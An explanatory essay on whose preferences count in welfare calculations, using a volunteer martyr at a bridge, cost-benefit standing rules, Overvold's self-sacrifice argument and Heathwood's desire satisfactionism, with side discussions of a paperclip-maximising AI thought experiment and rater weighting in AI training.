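# Whose preferences count in a welfare calculation, and whether a desire to be a martyr is a benefit

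## What a welfare calculation adds up

A welfare calculation compares options by adding up how well people's lives would go under each. Governments do a rough version when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. Utilitarians think morality requires only that we make total welfare as large as possible, so for them the calculation would in principle settle every moral question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, "welfare" in this sense means what is ultimately good for a person, which is different from what is morally good. Giving money to a development charity, for example, may be morally good and may benefit other people without being good for the giver.

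That distinction usually makes little difference to the arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for a martyr, someone who knowingly accepts death or grave loss for another person or a cause. Suppose a resistance unit needs someone to stay behind and destroy a bridge so that the people of a nearby village have time to escape an approaching army. Whoever does it will die. One volunteer is thirty and healthy, has thought it over, and wants to die for this cause more than he wants anything else. If he does, anyone calculating welfare must decide whether to give him a very high number, because he got what he most wanted, or a very low one, because he lost some forty years of life.

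The basic form of the calculation is short:

W = Σ aᵢwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the welfare of person i, the sum runs over everyone in the calculation, and aᵢ is an optional weight. If every weight is 1, W is total welfare. Someone who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to the badly off can give those people larger weights. A person's welfare can be negative, since a life of unrelieved agony may be worse for that person than no life at all. Whoever does the calculation works out W for each option and compares the results, so the decision depends only on how much each person's welfare changes from one option to another.

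Suppose the villagers together gain 30 units if the volunteer goes, whether going is good or bad for him. If he loses 40, the total falls by 10, which counts against the mission. If he gains 10, the total rises by 40, which counts in favour of it.

Anyone calculating welfare first has to settle three things: who is in the sum (surely the villagers, but perhaps also the advancing soldiers or people not yet born), what makes a given wᵢ high or low, and what evidence to use in estimating it. People easily confuse these questions, partly because the word "preference" comes up in all three. One can ask whose preferences count, whether welfare consists in getting what one prefers, and whether choices show what people prefer. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, keeps the questions separate. On the theories he defends, satisfying preferences constitutes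 welfare, whereas on a rival view preferences are only evidence of it. He treats the choice of weights as a separate matter, with no bearing on which theory of welfare is right.

### Three accounts of welfare

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into three groups, and most later writers have kept this division. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues for a different classification, reproduces his definitions. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

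A hedonist in the style of Jeremy Bentham scores a life by the duration and intensity of its pleasures and pains. The volunteer may feel some hours of exaltation, probably mixed with fear, before he dies, but he loses forty years of ordinary enjoyment. The hedonist counts this as a large loss unless those years were going to be wretched. If the villagers get away after he is dead, the hedonist adds nothing to his score, because he never has the experience of knowing it.

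Desire theory gives a less settled answer. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out its simplest form, in which a person benefits whenever something he wants to happen does happen, even if he feels no satisfaction or never knows about it. Most desire theorists add that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. There are then two ways to score a whole life. One can add up the desires satisfied in it and subtract those frustrated, or one can ask which whole life the person most wants to lead and call that one the best. Heathwood points out that these can disagree, since a person may prefer a life with less desire satisfaction in it. The volunteer, for example, most wants the life that ends at the bridge. But that life leaves out every desire he would have had and satisfied between thirty and seventy, so it may come out well behind when we add up satisfactions.

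The volunteer's wish to die can't be dismissed as a passing mood, because it is steady and concerns the shape of his whole life. The encyclopedia entry on well-being gives the example of a passing wish to die, in which a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. A theory that counted only his desires at that moment would imply, implausibly, that pulling the trigger is good for him. The usual fix is to count desires over the whole life, which avoids that result for the boy but does not settle the volunteer's case.

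On an objective list theory, whether martyrdom benefits the volunteer depends on what is on the list. Death deprives him of decades of friendship and knowledge. If the list also contains achievement or virtue, he gains something as well, and on one reading of Aristotle he could gain more than he loses. According to the encyclopedia entry, Aristotle gave weight to nobility, which one might see as worth more to a person than any other part of his welfare.

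The figures below are invented to show how much the entries can differ. A year of ordinary life counts as 1 unit, an exalted last day also counts as 1, and a dying wish counts as 15 if it is satisfied.

| How the calculator scores his life | Change for the volunteer if he goes | Change in the total, with +30 for the villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 − 40 = −39 | −9 |
| Desire theory, adding up satisfactions | 15 − 40 = −25 | +5 |
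| Desire theory, ranking whole lives | above 0 | above +30 |
| Objective goods, with no place for noble action | −40 | −10 |
| Objective goods, with noble action placed highest | above 0 | above +30 |

The second row is the least reliable. Valuing his wish at 45 instead of 15 would turn his loss into a gain, and it is hard to know how to establish which figure is right.

### Kinds of preference

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a desire as an attitude in favour of one thing and a preference as a ranking of one thing against another. The volunteer presumably desires both to live and to die for the cause, and his preference reflects which desire takes priority. Harsanyi therefore thought that philosophers who speak of "desire theory" would do better to speak of preferences. The older name has stuck, but the difference seldom matters as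 long as one remembers that a man who wants to die may also want other things.

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something in itself, not merely as a means. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel, so the snow does her no good. Most desire theorists therefore count only intrinsic desires. Heathwood is not sure this is quite right, because a father may want to see top marks on his son's report card only as a means, yet the marks seem good for the father when they come. If only intrinsic desires count, we need to know whether the volunteer wants to die for its own sake, and we may not be able to tell from what he says. If he wants to die only because the bridge must come down, then the villagers' escape counts and his death by itself does not. But if he wants to give his life, and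 would be disappointed to see the bridge fall without him, his death is part of what he wants for its own sake.

Harsanyi also distinguished between actual and informed preferences. A person's actual preferences are the ones he has, which his choices and words indicate. His informed preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Ron prefers medicine B because he believes it is the best treatment, but it would do almost nothing against his type of the disease. The best treatment is medicine A, which he would prefer if he knew the medical facts, so A is his informed preference. Harsanyi held that welfare economics and ethics should work with informed preferences, and that Ron acts against his own true interests if he takes B. But he thought that forcing A on Ron would be justified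 only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to Ron himself or serious damage to innocent bystanders.

Since nobody has direct access to the facts, Harsanyi conceded that the calculator can only ask what a person would prefer if his beliefs matched the calculator's own best information. Two calculators with different information may therefore give the same person different informed preferences, and a person who does the calculation for himself will always find that his informed and actual preferences coincide. Ron wants what his doctor wants, his own recovery, but is wrong about how to get it. The volunteer is in the same position if he believes that the bridge is the army's only way across and there is a ford a mile upstream, and his informed preference may well be to live. If he isn't wrong about the bridge or anything else, his preference is already informed and the correction changes nothing.

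Writers disagree about how much information a person needs for his preferences to count. Fumagalli reserves the word "informed" for a looser standard, which can count a person's preferences even if his knowledge is incomplete and his preferences are partly inconsistent. He calls the standard that requires complete information and unlimited powers of thought "ideal", and thinks it is untenable.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a stated preference is one that the person reports, in words or in a rating. The simplest rule for revealed preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives in formal terms, is that X is at least as good as Y for a person if he chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. The volunteer reveals a preference for the mission by going when he could have stayed, and he states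 the same preference when he tells his commander that he wants to go. The two conflict in Harsanyi's example of a heavy smoker, who says that he would much rather quit and asks a doctor for help, but keeps smoking. Harsanyi took the wish to quit to be the smoker's genuine preference, so he did not think that behaviour always shows what a person genuinely prefers.

### From happiness to preference

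In 1871, the economist W. S. Jevons still took utility to be the balance of pleasure over pain. In 1920, A. C. Pigou accepted that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he wanted something that science could measure. As Heathwood recounts, he proposed using money to measure people's desires and aversions, and treating these as evidence of those states. According to the encyclopedia entry on preferences, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should say only which option a person ranks higher. The entry also describes Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether, though most economists did not go that far. At some point in this history, many welfare economists stopped treating preference satisfaction as a sign of welfare and began treating it as welfare itself.

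A ranking alone can't be added up, however, because a sum needs quantities. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to get quantities from choices between gambles. Their method assigns 1 to a person's best outcome and 0 to his worst. If he is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best and an 80 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a value of 0.2. For the volunteer, dying at the bridge while the village escapes might score 1, dying with the village 0, and slipping away alone and living to seventy 0.2. These values could be a perfectly accurate record of his preferences.

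Those numbers are on his private scale, and adding them to other people's requires a common one. Harsanyi suggested imagining being in each person's position with that person's own attitudes, then asking which combination one would rather have. For example, one could compare having the volunteer's situation and devotion with having a villager's situation and attachments. Harsanyi admitted that nobody who does this gets rid of personal bias completely, but he thought people could come close enough for the exercise to be worthwhile.

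Harsanyi gives two reasons for basing welfare on preferences rather than happiness. The practical one is that anyone can observe a choice, while happiness is open only to introspection. The one he regards as basic is that people want real success, love and respect, not only pleasant states of mind, and would not settle for an illusion of these things even if they could never tell the difference. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point in 1974 with his experience machine, which would give a person any experiences he liked for as long as he was plugged in, even for the rest of his life. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a mistake. The encyclopedia entry on well-being warns against dismissing hedonism on this case alone, since hedonists can question how far we should trust our intuitions about it. Still, the case shows that a theory based on what people want will often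 give different results from one based on how they feel.

Harsanyi also argued that a happiness theory cannot make room for true altruism. Parents who make great sacrifices do it mainly for their children's happiness, he says, and it would be absurd to claim that they are really seeking their own. He is right about parents, but he seems to be arguing against a different theory, a theory of motives on which people always act for the sake of their own happiness. One can reject that theory and still think that a parent's own life goes well only to the extent that it is happy. The sacrifice is then a loss to the parent for the sake of the child. So his argument is a good reason for economists to explain behaviour by preferences, but a much weaker reason to measure a person's welfare by them.

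The martyr problem comes from that gap, because people can prefer an outcome for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. The encyclopedia entry on preferences lists concern for other people, views about social justice, and commitments to traditions and moral ideas among these reasons. It concludes that preference cannot be tied closely to both choice and welfare at the same time. Amartya Sen had made the same complaint in 1977. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objected that economists expected one ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, his idea of what should be done, and his actual choices. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". He used the word "commitment" for acting on principle against one's own interests. Commitment is important because, in the words quoted in *Amartya Sen’s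 commitments* (2012), it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

Some philosophers wanted to exclude from a person's utility any preferences about matters remote from his own life. Harsanyi called this sensible but doubted that it needed a special rule, because a sensible person gives such preferences very low priority anyway. That may be true of most people most of the time, but it is false of anyone who puts the distant future of his country above everything else, as martyrs often do. In the social total, Harsanyi would exclude these preferences, along with all other preferences about other people's affairs.

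Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction but keep preferences as evidence of welfare, which they consider reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that someone still has to show that this evidence is reliable enough. The volunteer may be an excellent judge of his own interests, but he does not meet the first condition, because he was not considering them when he chose the bridge. Cost-benefit analysts commonly infer preferences from what people are willing to pay, and a man who would give his life for a cause would presumably give his savings too. An analyst who took that payment as a measure of the benefit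 to him would record the largest benefits for the people who gave up the most.

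## Deciding whose welfare enters the total

Suppose a government is thinking of building a dam. The country's residents would lose 100 units of welfare and gain 70. Foreigners downstream would gain 60, because their fields would stop flooding. If only residents count, the total is 70 − 100 = −30, and the dam looks like a mistake. Counting the foreigners too brings the total to −30 + 60 = +30, and the dam looks like a good idea. We can't decide which total to use by doing more research on the river, because both rest on the same figures.

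Economists call this the question of standing. A person has standing if the analyst counts their welfare in the total. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, took the word from law, where people need standing to bring a case. They complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting, and they named foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals as difficult cases. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, points out that in practice nobody simply adds up effects "to whomsoever they accrue", as analysts sometimes say they do.

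Leaving it vague whose welfare counts leads to plain mistakes. In *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, Dobes gives the example of a tram in Canberra. The business case counted extra income tax as a benefit to the Australian Capital Territory, although income tax goes to the national government. The analysts could have counted the money from a national view, but they hadn't decided whose benefits they were adding up.

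Two replies to Whittington and MacRae took opposite approaches. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, thought that analysts could settle the disputed cases by looking at the value assumptions behind their method. According to Dobes, this led him to ignore national borders. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, held that questions about standing are questions about rights. On his test, as Dobes describes it, an American analysis counts only people who have a right to go to an American court. Canadians made ill by fumes from an American factory can't sue there, so their illness adds nothing to the factory's costs.

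Zerbe's test is easy to apply, but it is hard to see why access to a court should decide whether an illness matters. Trumbull's answer has a practical difficulty. According to Dobes, Whittington and MacRae objected in their own *Comment* (1990) that without a boundary, an analyst would have to trace costs and benefits endlessly. That is a good reason to ignore small and distant effects, but it does not help with the dam, where the analyst already has the figure of 60.

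### Foreigners

Dobes, in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis*, suggests that the usual reason for counting only residents is that they pay for the project through their taxes. This can't be quite right, since small children pay no income tax and nobody leaves them out. A better argument is that a government acts on its residents' behalf, much as a trustee manages money for particular people. A trustee who gave the money to strangers would do wrong even if the strangers needed it more. But this argument applies only to what a government may do with its residents' money. A utilitarian who wants to know whether the dam would make the world better has no reason to count only residents.

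One intermediate position is to give foreigners a smaller weight, using the aᵢ in the formula. At a weight of one half, the dam's total is −30 + 30 = 0, so any higher weight favours building it. Another is to count only residents' preferences, but include their concern for foreigners. Dobes cites a textbook that would allow an American study of acid rain in Canada to include what Americans would pay to reduce the damage, while ignoring what Canadians want. If residents near the dam would give up 40 to see their neighbours' fields protected, the residents' total becomes +10. The foreigners still have no standing, so the 40 would disappear if the residents stopped caring about them.

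The wider total is useful even to a government that cares only about its own people, because it shows that a deal could leave both groups better off. If the foreigners hand over 40 of their 60, residents end up 10 ahead and foreigners 20 ahead. Dobes notes that the World Bank expects countries that share a river to agree on compensation in advance. Without such a payment, residents still lose 30, and the foreigners' gain offsets that loss only if foreigners count.

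Few people would consistently exclude foreigners from the total. Dobes imagines a cyclone shelter in an area popular with foreign tourists, and doubts that any country would turn them away in a storm. It would be odd to build the shelter large enough for them and then value their lives at zero. The soldiers advancing on the volunteer's bridge are a more emotive case. If two of them would die in the explosion and lose 40 units each, including them lowers the total by 80, which is more than the villagers' gain of 30. Many people would still think the volunteer entitled to destroy the bridge, probably because they believe the villagers have a right to defend themselves. They can hold that view and still count the soldiers' losses.

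The United States has changed its official rule on counting effects on foreigners twice since 2023. The rule is in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies concentrated on citizens and residents and reported effects abroad separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). For the dam, the main analysis would show −30, with +60 reported separately. The 2023 version had agencies count effects on noncitizens living abroad in some cases (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*). The government rescinded that version in January 2025 (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

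The latest guidance on climate damage is a memo of 5 May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to stop putting a money value on damage from greenhouse gases unless a statute plainly requires it. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that Clark also revoked the earlier figure of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. Where the law requires a valuation, agencies are to consider only domestic effects unless the law demands more. Clark expected such cases to be "few to none", according to Argus Media, which quotes the memo.

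In 2026, American agencies do not ordinarily count climate damage abroad or put a figure on it at home, so most of this rule has little to do with standing. An American farmer who loses his crop to a drought has standing, but an agency deciding on a power plant's emissions will usually leave his loss out of the total. The budget office reasoned that the uncertainties are too great. But an analyst who is unsure of a figure can give a range, and leaving the figure out has the same effect on the total as entering zero.

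### Future people, children and animals

It is no less bad for future people to be harmed just because they can't yet sue anyone, pay taxes or say what they want. If waste buried today leaks in 2150 and gives a woman cancer, she will be as ill as someone who gets the same cancer from a leak now. The usual objection is that we know little about future people's lives and wishes. This is a serious objection to guessing what scenery they will enjoy, but a much weaker one to assuming that they will want to avoid cancer.

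Even if a future person has standing, we must still decide how much her welfare counts. Economists usually discount future benefits, and at 3 per cent a year a benefit of 100 a century from now counts as about 5 today. This is easy to defend for money, because money invested today can grow. If we apply the same rate to welfare itself, we treat her cancer a century from now as about a twentieth as bad as the same cancer today, merely because of its date.

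It is also hard to decide whose welfare to count when a decision affects who will be born. Suppose ten people will each have a welfare of 5, and a policy would reduce this to 4.5 but lead to the birth of two more people, also at 4.5. The total rises from 50 to 54 if we count all twelve, but falls to 45 if we count only the ten who will exist either way. This case resembles the dam, except that dropping the dam leaves some foreigners worse off, whereas if the government drops the policy, the two extra people never exist and nobody has missed anything. That seems a good reason to leave them out of the total. But if their lives would be unrelieved agony, at −5 each, most of us would think this a strong reason not to bring them into existence, and it is hard to see how it could be one if their welfare doesn't count.

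Children have standing on almost any view, but an analyst may have to count their welfare without following their preferences, as when a four-year-old does not want a vaccination. Harsanyi would go by her informed preferences, but someone who could weigh all the facts would hardly be a child any more. For people who can't express preferences, Whittington and MacRae allow the analyst to count their welfare directly, or to let others whom they did not choose represent them. Parents are the obvious representatives. But if we measure a child's safety by what her parents would pay for it, the figure depends on their income and affection, and a neglected child's safety is valued at very little. An older child may also know some things better than her parents do, such as whether she is miserable at school. The disagreement about fetuses is deeper, because people dispute whether a fetus is yet someone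 whose welfare could be counted.

A hedonist has no good reason to leave out animals that can suffer. The main objection is that we can't compare their welfare with ours. Harsanyi's method of imagining oneself in another's place is difficult with other people and close to hopeless with a hen. But not knowing how bad something is for a hen is no reason to assume that it isn't bad at all. Analysts can avoid the comparison by counting what people would pay to protect animals, as they can with Canadians affected by acid rain. This favours animals that people like, so pandas would count for a lot and rats for nothing, though a rat can presumably suffer as much as a panda.

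### People who gain from crime

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime much as economists treat pollution. He defined the net harm of a crime as the victim's loss minus the offender's gain. Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 to its owner and 80 to the man who steals it. The net harm is only 20, so a police patrol that costs 50 for each theft it prevents is not worth the money. If the thief's gain is not counted, the harm is 100 and the patrol is worth the money.

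*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) describes the argument that followed. George Stigler asked in 1970 what evidence there was that society places any positive value on a murderer's gain from murder. Lewin and Trumbull argued in 1990 that when a society calls something a crime, it has already judged that the act has no social value. David Friedman objected that this assumes the answer the calculation was supposed to produce. If we decide at the start that benefits to bad people don't count, any rule against bad people will automatically pass.

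Friedman's objection is strongest when the law itself is in dispute. Zerbe (2023), in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, would value stolen goods at zero in the thief's hands, except when the question is whether the act should be illegal. His discussion of slavery shows why he needs the exception. Whether abolition passes a cost-benefit test may depend on whether the analyst counts the compensation that slaves would demand for remaining slaves. Zerbe concedes that counting it assumes that slaves have standing, which is the point in dispute. A rule that takes standing from the law therefore works tolerably well for bicycle theft, where hardly anyone wants to change the law, but it cannot be used to show that a law is unjust.

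This matters for martyrs because the authorities often consider them criminals. If the approaching army's government already claims the territory, destroying the bridge is a crime under its law, and an official who ignored all illegal gains would leave the volunteer's success out of the total. Miceli makes a similar point about civil disobedience. People who break a law because they think it is wicked are hard to fit into a theory that criminal acts have no value because they are immoral.

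Much of the difficulty goes away if we ask which of a person's gains should count, as well as whether the person should. *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) treats these as separate questions. A bicycle thief who breaks his leg is in as much pain as anyone else, and a hospital planning its services should count him, but we can still refuse to count his enjoyment of the bicycle. Similarly, a spiteful man keeps his standing even if we decide that his spite should add nothing to the total.

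### Whether having preferences is enough

Everyone considered so far, apart perhaps from fetuses, can feel pleasure and pain or will be able to. But it isn't obvious that a desire theory should require feeling. Philosophers sometimes discuss an imaginary AI system called Clippy, which wants only that there be as many paperclips as possible. Helping Clippy means making paperclips, including ones it will never know about, rather than giving it a pleasant life. If we could make more paperclips by melting Clippy down than it would ever make by itself, it would want us to melt it down. Clippy would then be a kind of martyr, and on the simplest desire theory its destruction would be the best thing that could happen to it.

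If Clippy, an AI that wants there to be more paperclips, were conscious and worried that there wouldn't be enough, many of us would feel some inclination to make a few. If Clippy were instead an automated factory with the same goal but no feelings, most of that sympathy would disappear. A desire theorist could say that this difference is mere prejudice. But if we are right to care less about the factory, consciousness matters as well as desire, and the theorist has to explain why a being's desires should count only if it also has feelings.

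Another problem is deciding what counts as a preference. If a system has preferences whenever assuming so helps us predict its behaviour, then thermostats and viruses may have them, and perhaps corporations too. A stricter test, such as requiring an inner model of the world and an ability to plan, would exclude the thermostat but not the paperclip factory.

Suppose a warehouse full of paperclips would benefit each of a billion distant Clippies by a millionth of a unit. The total benefit would be 1,000 units, so we should build the warehouse rather than rescue the villagers, who would gain only 30. This would be true even if the Clippies never found out about the warehouse. If a machine kept producing new systems with random goals, we would have to keep rearranging the world to suit them. Anyone who owned such a machine could choose the goals and so decide what the rest of us ought to do.

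Counting only systems that someone has built doesn't entirely settle whose welfare to include. Clippy cares about paperclips and not about itself, so it might prefer that we use the steel for paperclips and never build it. If such preferences count even when the system that would have them never exists, we have to consider every possible system with every possible goal. For each one that would want more paperclips, another would want fewer, and it is hard to believe that considering them all tells us anything about what to do.

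We can avoid these problems by giving up the idea that welfare is whatever a being wants overall, but then we will sometimes help people in ways they object to. Someone who drags the volunteer off the bridge for his own good gives him forty more years of life, and he may never forgive it. That is a real drawback, though it seems easier to accept than the warehouse. Satisfying a being's preferences can benefit it only if it can fare well or badly, and the fact that a system pursues a goal isn't enough to show that it can.

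### Having standing and being asked

Deciding that someone counts does not ensure that the data include her preferences, and people who aren't supposed to count are sometimes included by accident. Dobes and his colleagues interviewed Australian state officials, who said they always counted benefits to their own state's residents only. When asked about a new road from the airport to the city centre, the same officials said they would count the time saved by everyone in every vehicle. That would include tourists, because nobody can separate them from residents in the traffic figures.

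Surveys more often err by leaving people out. An analyst may intend to count every resident equally, but if she sends out a questionnaire in only one language and can't correct for the residents who can't read it, she effectively gives them a weight of zero. People with spare time are also more likely to answer, and their preferences may differ from those of people who work two jobs.

The same thing can happen when developers train AI models on human judgements. In a common method, raters choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching slides, illustrates the problem with an invented conference that has 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. An AI assistant learns from past reviews how to help people write new ones. Its designers train it mostly on the work of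 reviewers who write long, prompt reviews. The assistant therefore learns more from a professor with a light teaching load who writes 800 words than from a postdoctoral researcher who works sixty hours a week and writes 400 words at midnight.

It then gets better at helping the professor, who uses it more and so supplies more data. The researcher finds it useless and gives up. In the slides' simple model, an initial advantage of 10 per cent grows to 40 per cent after 15 rounds. These figures are illustrative and were not measured in a real system.

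Even without this feedback, counting reviews can give a different result from counting reviewers. Suppose 20 senior people write 10 reviews each and 80 junior people write 2 each. The senior people are a fifth of the reviewers but write 200 of the 360 reviews, or about 56 per cent. If they like blunt reviews and the junior people prefer gentle ones, an assistant that follows the majority of reviews will be blunt, although four in five reviewers wanted the opposite. Each senior person gets five times the weight of a junior one, probably without anyone having decided this.

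The designers could give each reviewer equal weight, or ensure that the assistant learns from a minimum number of reviewers in each group. According to the slides, this takes more data for the same overall quality. It also does nothing for people who write no reviews. The people whose papers are reviewed have to live with the blunt reviews, so they surely have standing in any calculation of whether the assistant does more good than harm, but nobody has asked them.

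Nobody can ask martyrs, the people who matter most here, whether their deaths were good for them. Suppose that after the war a historian asks the surviving members of the resistance whether it was good for the volunteers to die as they did. Even if every survivor answers, she will have no answers from the volunteers who stayed at a bridge and died.

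## Deciding whether a wanted sacrifice benefits the person who makes it

The volunteer at the bridge knew he would die, wanted to go more than he wanted anything else, and went. According to desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants. If that is right, he seems to have benefited greatly, and we were wrong to think that he sacrificed anything. Many philosophers find this so hard to believe that they take it as a reason to reject desire theory, or at least to change it.

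### The argument that nobody can sacrifice himself

Overvold (1980) gives the best-known version of this objection in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*. He argues against theories that equate a person's interests with his informed preferences. These theories count every desire the person would still have if fully informed, so a wish for someone else's happiness counts just as a wish for a good meal does.

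Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, quotes Overvold's example of a father who wants more than anything for his four sons to go to an expensive private college. He has almost nothing except a very large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. Four years later his eldest son starts college, and all four eventually finish their education and lead very happy lives.

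The argument that the father sacrificed nothing goes like this:

1. The father acted voluntarily and knew what would follow, so he did what he most wanted to do.
2. What is best for a person is whatever he most wants when he knows the facts.
3. So killing himself was the best thing the father could have done for himself.
4. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person could have done something else that was better for him.
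5. So the father did not sacrifice himself.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of the father's life, so if it works, nobody has ever knowingly and voluntarily sacrificed himself. But the father obviously did, because he gave up what would have been a long and decent life so that his sons could have better ones. Overvold concluded that what is best for a person can't simply be whatever he most wants.

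The argument applies only to people who know they will end up worse off overall. Desire theory can account for a man who throws away a winning lottery ticket by mistake, because he doesn't mean to lose a fortune, and for a student who skips a party to study, because the student may be giving up a small pleasure for a better job.

Richard Brandt once defended a theory of this kind but later accepted the criticism. Sen's 1977 complaint had already included a charge of "definitional egoism". Heathwood also quotes D. W. Haslett's example of a man who sets himself on fire to protest against nuclear weapons because he thinks his death might do humanity a great deal of good. The man regrets having to die, but he prefers this protest to anything else he could do, so the theory implies that burning to death is in his interests.

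Overvold used "want" for anything that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty. This was his reply to the objection that people often do things they don't want to do because they think it their duty. His definition makes it hard to deny that people do what they most want, but much easier to deny that getting what they want is good for them. If a woman visits a tedious uncle purely out of duty, it would be odd to say that the visit benefits her just because something moved her to make it.

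Perhaps only some kinds of desire matter for welfare. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, discusses Heathwood's later proposal to count only desires that involve genuine attraction, such as enthusiasm or excitement. This would exclude the reluctant niece's desire. But Mariqueo-Russell points out that a parent who is about to die to save her children from something terrible may feel real enthusiasm for doing so. The volunteer may well feel the same, so we can't explain his loss by saying he never really wanted to go.

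Hedonists can accept that a wanted sacrifice may leave a person worse off, since someone can knowingly choose the less pleasant of two lives. Overvold thought that things other than pleasure, such as knowledge and achievement, also make people's lives go better. He kept desire theory but counted only some of a person's desires.

### Adding up the satisfactions in each life

Heathwood thinks that desire theory can count every desire and still allow for self-sacrifice. In his view, we should compare the father's two possible lives by adding up the desire satisfactions in each and subtracting the frustrations, an approach he calls Desire Satisfactionism. He thinks it is a mistake to show the father both lives and ask which he prefers, which he calls Life Preferentism.

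To apply this, we need to know what happens if the father lives. Heathwood supposes that he struggles to pay for college and fails. His sons have decent lives, though less happy ones. He feels guilty from time to time but gets over it, and he goes on to have a long and quite satisfying life. He knows all this when he makes his decision. With some invented figures, the two lives might look like this from that day on:

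| | If he dies | If he lives |
|---|---|---|
| His wish for his sons to go to college | +100 | −100 |
| Fear before death | −40 | 0 |
| Guilt | 0 | −100 |
| Thirty ordinary years, at 15 a year | 0 | +450 |
| Total | +60 | +250 |

These entries are for desires rather than feelings, so the guilt counts because he would badly want to be rid of it. The father prefers to die, but living would be better for him by 190. He therefore sacrifices 190 units of his own welfare for his sons, even when all his desires are counted.

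A person could see all this clearly and still choose the shorter life, even though the longer one has more of what he wants. Heathwood points out that people put off going to the dentist even when they know vividly that they will be sorry later. That may be weakness of will, so he adds another case. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan a life of luxury, which she will want, while everyone else is miserable. Or she can have a life of hard work, which she will hate, while everyone else flourishes. Whichever she chooses, she will no longer care how other people are doing. The life of luxury would satisfy far more of her desires, but she cares about other people now, so she chooses the hard work. She hasn't misunderstood anything, and nobody would call her weak-willed.

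This way of scoring lives also works better when people change their minds. Suppose the father doesn't kill himself at forty, and at seventy he is very glad he didn't. If the better life is the one he prefers, living on was worse for him when he was forty and better for him when he was seventy. But as Heathwood says, asking how good a whole life is relative to a particular time makes no more sense than asking how long it is relative to a particular time. The balance of satisfactions and frustrations in a life doesn't depend on when we ask about it.

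There is also less need to correct preferences that rest on ignorance. Someone who goes cycling without knowing that it will rain is doing what he prefers at the time. Once he is soaked, he will badly want to be indoors. That later preference counts against the ride, so we don't need to work out what he would have wanted if he had seen the forecast.

The fishing trips the father would want to go on at sixty seem to matter to his good, even if he doesn't care about them at forty. A defender of his choice might object that his good should depend on what he cares about, but Heathwood replies that these later concerns are still his own. Similarly, a teenager who smokes because he doesn't care about his health at sixty still harms himself.

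So self-sacrifice is possible on a desire theory, but the theory has odd results about who makes one. Suppose the father cares twice as much about college, so each 100 for his wish becomes 200. Dying now comes to 200 − 40 = +160 and living to −200 − 100 + 450 = +150, so he gains 10 by killing himself. Yet he loses the same thirty years as before. A desire theorist can say that those years would have been worse for him, since he would have failed at what he cared about most. That is true up to a point, but it means that a more devoted martyr sacrifices less, other things being equal, and that a welfare calculation would have to record a smaller loss for him.

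Heathwood accepts a milder result of the same kind. If someone would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that he would be worse off keeping the money, giving it away isn't literally a sacrifice. That seems fine for a donation. But if guilt would lower the father's welfare by 300 instead of 100, his welfare from living would be only +50, and by the same reasoning his death isn't a sacrifice either. Most of us would find this harder to accept, and would probably tell him to get help with the guilt.

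### Desires fulfilled after death

Not everyone would give the father 100 for his sons' education if he dies. His eldest son starts college four years after the father's death, so the father no longer exists when his strongest desire is satisfied. Heathwood lists the sons' going to college among the satisfactions of the shorter life. If nothing that happens after a person's death can benefit him, we have to remove the 100, and the value of the shorter life falls from +60 to −40. The −100 stays in the longer life, because the father is alive when his sons miss their chance. Killing himself now would then leave him 290 worse off than living on, rather than 190.

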